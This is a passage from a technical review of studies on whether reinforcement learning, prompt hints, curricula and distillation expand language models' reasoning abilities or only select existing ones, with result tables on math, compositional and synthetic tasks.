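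DELTA reports a similar result without partial credit. Training on some basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on REGEX, which involves matching colour patterns, prepared the model to master HAS. Following the basic puzzles with COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, did not, although REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult.

In mathematics, adding easier problems can even hinder learning on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. Training on 256 of these raised pass@16 on them to 32.9%, but only to 23.8% when 256 easier problems were added. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training concentrates on problems that already produce rewards and progress on the others stalls. The star graphs probably differ because one procedure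 solves them all, while a hard competition problem may need an idea that the easier ones never use.

Qu and colleagues also tried to encourage exploration more generally by rewarding the model for choosing tokens more randomly, allowing larger updates on rare successes, and optimising pass@k directly. None of these methods made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

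### Hints in the prompt

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, puts the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt as a hint. For each hard problem, they look for the shortest opening from which the starting model can reach the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. It trains only to write what comes after the hint, not to reproduce the hint.

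Practising with hints can help a model solve problems without them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of reaching a useful halfway point without a hint and a 2% chance of finishing from there. It solves the whole problem 0.02% of the time, so about one group of eight rollouts in 625 contains a success. With a hint that supplies the halfway point, about one group in seven does. If training on the hinted problem then raises the chance of finishing from 2% to 50%, the model solves the problem without a hint 0.5% of the time, and about one unhinted group in 25 contains a success, which is often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to continue without hints.

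The table gives results without hints. HMMT is a student mathematics competition, and its problems were not part of the training set.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
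| SFT on the human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| SFT on hints plus the model's own correct completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

The researchers chose these problems because the model had failed each one 128 times, but it solved them in 0.6% of a new batch of attempts (first row). Many of the supposedly unsolvable problems were therefore just hard, which also explains how plain reinforcement learning made so much progress on them.

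Hints brought a clear further gain at pass@16 in the first two results columns, but those columns cover the training problems. The effect on other problems was mixed. With 1,000 easier problems in the training set, adding hinted hard problems raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4% on HMMT, but only from 83.8% to 84.3% on AIME 2025.

Transfer also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it, the model did better with hints and worse without them. They think that restating the hint teaches the model to work from points it could plausibly reach by itself. Learning to finish from a point the model never reaches would be of little use without hints.

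Developers have begun to use hints in large models. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial solution sketches to hard problems and withdrawing them as the model improves. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model is given a failed attempt and the correct solution, and learns to write hints that both produce successes and are likely to transfer. *AutoScaffold* (2026) adjusts the hints during training. After it raised the hint ratio from 25 to 45 or 50 on problems with no successes, the model solved about 55–60% of them at least once the next time. Because the model had larger hints, these successes show that the problems had become usable for training, but not that the model could solve them alone.

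### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* trains a student model on problems near the limit of its ability, with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the student first attempts every training problem 256 times, which shows roughly where that limit lies. The teacher then writes detailed solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit, depending on the model and the round, and the student trains on them with SFT. Finally, the student trains with GRPO on a range of problems around the limit.

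The table shows pass@256 for the starting model, then after plain RLVR, then after the curriculum:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 / 50.0 / 60.0 | 53.3 / 53.3 / 63.3 | 95.4 / 95.6 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 / 26.7 / 52.2 | 26.7 / 26.7 / 45.6 | 94.1 / 92.4 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 / 36.7 / 50.0 | 12.2 / 36.7 / 33.3 | 91.7 / 96.4 / 94.8 |
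| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 / 36.7 / 60.0 | 20.0 / 10.0 / 20.0 | 73.6 / 55.4 / 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 / 13.3 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 13.3 / 16.7 | 78.2 / 84.2 / 85.6 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But Llama gained nothing on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 0.8 points on MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B did better with plain RLVR on two of the three benchmarks.

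Across the five models, the paper reports 538 cases in which a starting model could not solve a problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, and failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for ordinary RLVR.

The exact numbers are uncertain, however. The table's scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 53 unsolved problems, but the paper counts 86. The paper also gives that model's AIME 2024 score after the curriculum as 60.0% in one place and 50.0% in another, and the lower score would only match plain RLVR. Even after 256 failed attempts at a problem, a model's true success rate on it could be as high as about 1.2%.

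The DeepSeek model's scores before training are also suspiciously low. It learned from a much stronger reasoning system, yet it scored below the raw Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, probably because a token limit cut off its long responses. Qu and colleagues warn that such limits make problems look harder than they are, and that models can learn to shorten their reasoning without discovering anything new. Some of the model's gains may come from this shortening.

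The teacher's solutions also make the result harder to interpret. A few dozen examples are far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, but they may have drawn out skills the model already had or introduced a method it lacked. The study is stronger evidence that post-training as a whole can extend what a model can do than that reinforcement learning alone can.

### Did training only chain existing parts?

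A defender of the selection account can reply that the starting models already had all the parts of these solutions. On this view, partial credit makes each part more reliable until a complete solution appears, and the all-or-nothing reward then reinforces the combination.

Sun and colleagues' example responses offer some support for this reply. When asked for a factory that detects blue, red, red, red, the untrained model already plans a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the pattern it has seen. But its program omits the keywords that declare each node's type, and it rejects the robot at the first wrong colour instead of continuing to look for the pattern. The plan mentions staying in the same state after a wrong colour, but the program never does this. The trained model's program includes the keywords and sends the robot back to the right earlier state.

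As in the 30-step example, small errors of this kind could produce a score of zero. The trained model's program contains 24 routing decisions. If the untrained model got each one right 65% of the time, independently, it would write the whole program correctly about once in 31,000 attempts, and 128 attempts at each of 100 problems would probably include no successes. If it got each decision right 99.9% of the time, it would write the whole program correctly in 98% of attempts.

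The result is much harder to explain as selection of a complete strategy. With 12,800 failures, the mixture bound implies that any single mode that solves nearly all the test problems accounts for at most about 0.023% of the starting model's responses. At that limit, even 100 steps of plain GRPO would have sampled the mode about 18 times, and a few rewarded successes should have been enough to start reinforcing it. Plain GRPO made no progress, which suggests that the mode was rarer still or did not exist. The bound's assumptions may not hold for strategies, and the training settings list only one random seed, so this argument is strong but not conclusive.

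Several experiments could help to separate chaining from new learning:

- Give the starting model the trained model's solution up to each decision and measure how often it makes the right choice next. If every correct choice is fairly common, the parts were already there. If some choice remains extremely rare even after a correct beginning and with a good prompt, training probably created that part.
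- Let the starting model revise its programs using the same test scores, without changing its parameters. If this finds full solutions with a similar number of samples, training may have added little beyond making the results of a search permanent.
- Show the starting model several complete Manufactoria programs for other tasks. If it then begins to solve HAS problems, its zero score came partly from unfamiliarity with the syntax.

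Even if chaining is the right explanation, nothing in 12,800 samples from the starting model indicated what training would achieve. The trained model writes complete programs almost every time, including for patterns not used in training.

These results don't directly show what a true base model could learn, because DELTA, POPE and the star-graph study all started from instruction-tuned models, as did at least two of the five comparisons in the curriculum study. The original base models might have done worse, because they had not learned to follow a page of unfamiliar rules, or better at large k, because post-training can reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Instruction tuning may also have helped the training work. Qu and colleagues argue that hints help only if the model can follow an instruction to build on them, and earlier post-training had already strengthened that skill.

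## Building new procedures from known steps

Composition is the hardest case to classify because a model may be able to do every step of a procedure but never complete the whole procedure. As in the 30-step example, whether training added anything then depends on whether we look at single steps or complete solutions.

A strategy for organising steps is itself a mode, so the selection account predicts that the starting model should sometimes combine the steps correctly, however rarely. To test this, researchers need to know which steps the model had already learned, which was unclear for the factory programs in DELTA. Several groups have therefore taught a model the individual steps and then tested whether it learns to combine them through reinforcement learning. Longer problems usually have more steps, and Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers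 often conflate composition with length.

### Nested functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string operations, such as reversing a string or removing repeated adjacent letters. Each operation had a meaningless name like func_16. In the first stage, the model was given a function's definition and worked out its output for a given input. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, so it had to memorise what each name meant.

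In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Some training runs used single functions and others used pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a reward only for the correct final string. The researchers split the functions into two groups, trained on compositions from one group and tested on compositions from the other.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
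|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two nested functions also raised accuracy on four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two.

The first row shows that unreliable steps explain only part of the model's failures on pairs. After training on single functions, it got about 90% of them right. If it had applied one function and then the other, it should have solved about 0.9², or 81%, of the pairs, but it solved less than a third of that. Yuan and colleagues also had another model classify the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the responses from the model trained on single functions ignored the composition, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together.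 After reinforcement learning on pairs, no responses ignored the composition. The model solved 28% of the problems, and another 55% of its responses followed the nesting correctly but made a mistake inside one of the functions.

On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, where the starting model already did fairly well with many attempts, the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. A growing lead is not conclusive, because on the dice puzzles the trained model's lead also grew at first and then disappeared by 8,192 attempts.

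Training on pairs of string functions also improved performance on a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on string problems only. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was about 17% before the reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised the string pairs but had not learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

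Selection may still explain these results. Nested function calls are common in code, so Llama could almost certainly interpret f(g(x)) before the experiment. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 responses that each dealt with a single function, and its most common mistake afterwards was to deal with one function and stop. Reinforcement learning may have restored a behaviour that the first stage had suppressed. The Countdown result fits this explanation, since a general tendency to finish every part of a problem would help there too. This would be easy to test by telling the model, after the first stage, to work from the innermost function outwards. If its accuracy on pairs then rose to around 80%, the model already had the procedure before reinforcement learning.

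### A grammar in which every step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) train a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so its pretraining data is known. The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more fixed strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. A contraction does the reverse, so iq becomes s. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

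The researchers then gave the model a word to reduce to a single letter, writing out each step. The word ndiq takes three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

There are two kinds of valid shortcut. A macro contraction performs successive steps at once, such as qiq → a. A parallel contraction performs independent steps at once, such as ndiq → qs. Neither kind appeared in the pretraining data. The researchers call any other departure from the rules spurious.

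The reward was 1 if the response had the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. Nothing checked whether the steps obeyed the rules. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the researchers graded the problems by how far the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded this limit:

| Level | Ordinary steps that do not fit | Base model, 64 attempts | Base model, 1,024 attempts |
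|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Training used only levels 1 to 3, mostly level 1. The trained model nevertheless solved problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

At first, successful responses used almost only ordinary contractions, which became more reliable. Macro contractions began to increase only after about 5,000 iterations and overtook ordinary ones at about 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later still. The model found new macros throughout training, most rapidly at around iteration 10,000, but by the end it mostly reused macros it had found earlier.

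This history is stronger evidence than the zeros in the table. Levels 4 and 5 had 16 test problems each and together received 32,768 attempts, so a mode that solves most of these problems could still account for about 1 in 11,000 of the base model's responses. The training run drew at least 50,000 responses before macros became dominant, even if each iteration used only one prompt, so it could have sampled such a mode a few times. But if training had selected a ready-made mode that included the macros, they should have spread together. Instead, the model added them a few at a time over thousands of iterations.

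Selection may still have occurred at the level of tokens. During training, the program drew each token from the model's five most likely choices, so every token of a new macro must have been in the top five when the model first wrote that macro. The first use of a macro may have been a lucky combination of highly ranked tokens.

The result also depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might solve some of the harder problems by ordinary steps, in which case training taught it to write shorter solutions rather than to solve problems that were previously beyond it. But the limit cannot fully explain the result, because the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at more than a third of the level 1 problems, whose ordinary solutions fit within the limit.

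The model apparently needed to see runs of contractions during pretraining, not just the individual rules, before reinforcement learning could compress them. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions over expansions. With a weak preference, macros never reliably appeared. A stronger preference made contractions more common and also produced more runs of them. To separate these effects, the researchers built a dataset with as many contractions as one of the successful versions but fewer consecutive ones. Training from it produced few macros.

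### What failed attempts contribute

Both studies found that reinforcement learning performed much better than rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. In the grammar study, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off. It explored many shortcuts, but most were spurious. With GRPO, valid shortcuts became more common while spurious ones stayed rare.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trace this to the use that GRPO makes of failures. Take any pattern that a response might contain, such as an invalid step. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a prompt succeed, and the pattern occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). The advantages of the responses that contain the pattern therefore add up to

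√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

GRPO encourages a pattern that is more common among successes than among failures, and discourages one that is more common among failures.

In the string task, a response that skips a function can still be right by luck. For example, removing repeated letters does nothing to a string that has none. Suppose 3 of 16 rollouts succeed, and one of the successes and nine of the failures skip a function. The formula gives 6.24 × (0.33 − 0.69), or about −2.2, so GRPO discourages skipping. Rejection fine-tuning discards the 13 failures and trains the model to imitate all three successes, including the one that skipped a function.

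GRPO here reinforces steps that lead to the right answer, whether or not they are valid. If an invalid shortcut reached the right answer more often than the valid steps did, GRPO would reinforce it. The invalid shortcuts in the grammar disappeared because they tended to fail.

This explanation is also incomplete. In the example, 10 of the 16 rollouts skip a function but only one of the three successes does, so a model that imitated the successes perfectly would skip less often than before. If the success rates with and without skipping stayed the same, three rounds of imitation would cut skipping from 63% to about 4%. More generally, Abdulsalam and colleagues themselves derive that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning moves the model in the same direction as basic policy gradient. The difference must therefore come from small samples, large updates or something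 else that separates the two methods.

One possible explanation is that the two methods weight problems differently. When all four rollouts for an easy prompt succeed, rejection fine-tuning trains on all four, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt. When only one of four succeeds, GRPO gives that success an advantage of 1.73, three times what each success gets when three of four succeed. Rejection fine-tuning therefore puts much more of its training into problems the model can already solve. Running GRPO with the negative advantages set to zero would show how much training on the failures contributes.

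### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string, so the model may only have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger, had to simplify circuits of logic gates such as AND and exclusive-or. They replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens and rewarded only the final answer.

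The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solutions fitted within the line limit. When the solution had to be one, two, three or four lines shorter than the ordinary one, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 respectively with 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

The researchers also counted how often the trained model used particular shortcuts correctly. In the table, X and Y can be any expressions, ⊕ is exclusive-or, ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR and ¬ is NOT.

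| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses, out of circuits where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not memorised strings. It also applied a third shortcut that training had never required, but this closely resembles the first two. In all three, the part in brackets is always true or always false, and the model can drop it. The model never used the last shortcut, absorption, which works differently.

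Qwen3-4B seems to have learned the narrow skill of spotting a constant part and removing it in one step. A defender of selection could say that GRPO instead brought out general knowledge of Boolean algebra that the unfamiliar gate names had hidden, since all four identities were presumably in the model's pretraining data. The model's failure on absorption is some evidence against this, because absorption is a standard textbook law that such general knowledge might have included.

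### Routing problems to strategies the model already has

The main opposing evidence comes from *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In evaluation problems, the model must find the result from a starting value and a list of operations, while in inversion problems it is given the result and must find the starting value.

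The researchers used SFT to teach the model one or both of two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. On an inversion problem, it has to build up an equation in x and solve it. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from the end, which suits inversion problems and is clumsy for evaluation. SFT used problems with two to five operations, and reinforcement learning used six to nine. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems with one attempt each:

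| Strategies taught by SFT | Inversion, before → after | Evaluation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% |
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% |

A model with only one strategy never discovered the other. The model with both at first chose between them more or less at random, but within about 40 steps it had learned to match each problem to the suitable strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and consider it the main source of the gains. It closely matches the selection account.

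But one mode improved, which the strict selection account also rules out. The model that knew only backward reasoning had no other mode to select, yet its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. If errors in different operations are independent, its accuracy per operation rose from about 88% to 99.5%. The researchers call this strategy improvement, and it happened only when the reinforcement-learning problems were harder than the SFT problems.

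The table also suggests that neither mechanism would have achieved much without the other. With perfect routing between its two original strategies, the model would have solved about 68% of the problems, the average of forward reasoning's 97% on evaluation and backward reasoning's 39% on inversion. With improved strategies but random routing, it would have solved about 54%. With both, it solved 95.7%. The improvement made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This contradicts the claim that modes stay fixed, but it doesn't show that training enabled the model to solve problems it never could before.

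In a further experiment, the researchers linked short problems into chains, so that the answer to one appeared in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems substantially raised accuracy on them if SFT had included chains of two. If SFT had included only separate problems, accuracy did not improve at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with the string-function results.

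### Practising parts and practising wholes

Other studies have also found that a model which practises skills separately usually does not learn to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill, then tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the separate skills often improved greatly. For counting shapes in rotated polygons, for instance, it rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all.

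This is similar to the first row of the string-function table, and Yuan and colleagues suggest the same cause, that nothing in the training rewarded composition. But the combined problems in *OMEGA* also require more than doing one step after another. In one, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. This requires recognising that an idea about numbers carries over to polynomials, which neither training task teaches. The best combinations did improve, by 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one.

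*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on single data-structure operations, such as inserting a value, with models trained on sequences of operations. The data structures include arrays, heaps and search trees. Training on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest for segment trees, where the model must split an array into parts, process each part and merge the results. All the models were almost perfect on the individual steps, but the accuracy of the model trained on single steps quickly fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the arrays grew. A small test with software tools showed the same asymmetry.

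He and colleagues explain this by showing that the probability of failing a whole task is at most C · ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps and C measures how well single-step training covers the situations that arise during the task. C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, perfect coverage would limit failures to 20%. If some situation were five times as common in the long tasks as in single-step training, C would be 100 and the bound would rise to 100%, so the model could fail every time. At some points in a segment tree, the model must also choose which of several steps to do next. Single-step training never includes such a choice, so a low error rate on single steps doesn't guarantee that the model will choose correctly.

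Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, show that practice on composed problems works for ordinary mathematics too. They link two problems by defining a number in the second in terms of the answer to the first. If the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains a 1, the combined problem replaces the 1 with Y and adds that Y is 6 less than the first answer. They then tested models on chains of three problems:

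| Qwen3 base model | Trained on the original problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Two controls on the 4B model show that the link between the problems matters. Across six ordinary benchmarks, training on the original problems gave an average score of 28.1%, and training on the same number of linked pairs gave 30.3%. The score was 24.8% when the two problems were put in one prompt without a link, and 28.0% when the model was given the intermediate value instead of having to work it out.

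These results are stronger evidence that practice on composed problems helps than that it creates a new ability. The models trained on the original problems already solved 40% to 70% of the three-problem chains, so they could often compose. For the 4B model, raising the success rate on each part from about 74% to 89% would be enough to explain the whole gain.

### Why the studies disagree

The clearest explanation for many of the conflicting results is whether reinforcement learning included composed problems. Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues each tested this by starting from the same model and changing only the training problems, and both found that it mattered. The lack of composed problems in training accounts for much of the weak transfer in *OMEGA*, but not for the failure in the finite-field task, where the model trained on chains.

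Krishnamurthy and colleagues favour prior data as the explanation, and their comparison supports it, since the two models differed only in whether SFT had included two-part chains. The grammar experiment with fewer consecutive contractions also supports it. Earlier data may also explain why the string model needed no composed examples in the first stage, since an 8-billion-parameter model had already been trained on a great deal of nested code. This last explanation is a conjecture, and the models also differed in size, which none of these comparisons controlled for.

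All of these studies used a similar reward, a 1 or a 0 for the final answer, but it was more informative in some than in others. The string model practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve. The finite-field model started with chains of at least three parts. A blind guess on those chains is right one time in eleven, so more than half of all groups of eight rollouts would contain a success even if the model had no idea how to link the parts. GRPO would then reinforce whatever accompanied the lucky guesses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test whether easier chains would have helped. They could take the model that had seen no chains in SFT and start reinforcement learning with two-part chains. If it learned those and then longer ones, its earlier failure was due to difficulty, not a general inability to learn composition from rewards.

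Training length is the least tested explanation. Macros became common in the grammar only after about 5,000 iterations, while the finite-field runs stopped after 500 to 1,000 training steps. Anyone who stopped the grammar run that early would have concluded that reinforcement learning only makes known steps more reliable. But the data-structure models learned a good deal about sequences in 30 training steps, so long training is not always necessary. Training steps also involve different amounts of data in different studies. The finite-field runs also updated only a small set of added parameters and used a KL penalty 50 times as strong as in the grammar run. Doubling that penalty made almost no difference to rewards on the ordinary finite-field problems, but the researchers did not vary the penalty or the training length for the chains.

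## Skills copied from a stronger teacher

Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions the model writes itself, whereas in distillation a stronger model supplies them. Distillation is therefore the easiest way for post-training to teach a model something it could not already do, and most researchers who explain reinforcement learning's gains as selection accept that distillation can do this. It is less clear what the student copies and how much of it the student could already do.

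### Learning from solutions the student would not write

When developers fine-tune a student on a teacher's solutions, the loss for a solution y is −log q(y), where q(y) is the student's probability of writing it. This loss is a sum over tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 under the student adds about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. The strongest training signal therefore comes from the tokens the student is least likely to write, which reinforcement learning can rarely reward because the student rarely samples them.

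If the student gives the right token probability q, one SFT example raises that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − q. In basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for that token and 0 for any other, the model first has to sample the token, so the average change is proportional to q(1 − q). At q = 0.001, the SFT change is a thousand times larger. The gap is far wider if a solution depends on several such tokens, because the model has to sample them all in one attempt before policy gradient can reinforce them.

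A demonstration also contains far more information than a reward. A pass/fail check provides at most one bit, and only 0.011 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A 1,000-token solution in which the student gives each token a probability of 0.7 contains about 515 bits that the student could not have predicted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise contrasts the fixed number of bits per attempt from a reward with the number from a demonstration, which grows with the length of the response. Many of the extra bits only concern wording, though, so the advantage in learning a skill is smaller than these figures suggest.

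### Scoring the student's own writing

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions has a weakness, which is that the student only practises continuing the teacher's work. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response. The teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The advantage of a token is

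log π_T(token) − log π_S(token),

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.1. Every token gets its own score, so even a failed response provides useful feedback.

These scores measure what the teacher would do, and the teacher may be wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), distillation from a post-trained teacher worked even on problems the teacher could not solve. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student did not help, even on problems it always solved.

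The sampling problem partly returns, however, because the teacher scores only what the student writes, so it never scores a kind of argument that the student never begins. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation.

On-policy distillation is now a standard part of building large models. In the 2026 recipe that Lambert describes, developers fine-tune one general model, train copies of it into specialists, and then distil all the specialists into a single student. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the method, and lists DeepSeek-V4 and the latest GPT models among its users. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists and switched off all rewards from automatic checkers during distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each trained with SFT and then large-scale reinforcement learning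 in its own field. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, and that its developers compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step. This comparison gives some feedback even on tokens the student did not choose.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models derived from it: one trained with reinforcement learning, the developers' own instruction-tuned version, and one distilled from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k, whereas RLVR-trained models usually lose their lead as k grows. Wu and colleagues similarly found that SFT on outside solutions maintained or raised coverage.

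*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a comparison from a single 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's researchers ran reinforcement learning on it for more than 10,000 steps. Separately, they fine-tuned it on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows accuracy with one attempt per problem, where GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions:

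| Training of the 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Even a 7B model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, higher than the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. These large differences are in accuracy, not coverage, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1.

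*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that distilling small models directly from larger ones improved coverage (pass@64) as well as pass@1, and used a tenth as many GPU hours as the full four-stage training process. Tang and Yang (2026) point out in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint left pass@64 unchanged.

Later work suggests that the effect of on-policy distillation on coverage depends on the subject. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight student-teacher pairs with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, distillation raised pass@1 but lowered coverage at the largest budget in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and benchmark, or 12 of 16 with a different training set. One student gained 7.8 points on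 AIME 2024 at pass@1 but lost 16.7 at pass@1024. In programming and factual questions, distillation raised coverage at the largest budget in every combination. One student's gain on the programming test MBPP+ grew from 2.3 points with one attempt to 18.8 with 512.

That programming result is hard to explain as selection, since a growing lead means the student improved on problems it had rarely solved. But the student, Qwen3-1.7B, had already been through post-training, so some of the gain may come from restoring variety that an earlier stage had removed.

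*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) argues that distillation does not raise a student's single-attempt accuracy above the share of problems it could already solve in many attempts. The paper distils Qwen3-8B into smaller Qwen3 models and compares each student's accuracy afterwards with the share of problems it had solved in 32 or 48 attempts beforehand. Accuracy was lower in all 27 comparisons. This is a weak test, because a student could learn to solve many new problems and still score below that share. The better evidence is that problems the student had never solved before distillation accounted for at most an eighth of the gain in accuracy. The one clear exception was in competition mathematics, where the share of AIME 2026 problems that the 4B student solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%, or from 12 problems to 21. However, a problem the student had failed 48 times could still have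 had a success rate of up to about 6%, so some of the newly solved problems may already have been within its ability.

### Reasoning patterns and new knowledge

A teacher's solution conveys both a way of reasoning and knowledge. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the two. They sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for each of 7,500 training problems and kept only the problems it had solved at least once. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote up to four correct solutions to each remaining problem, and they trained the small model on those solutions. This was meant to teach the student only the teacher's way of reasoning, since it could already solve these problems.

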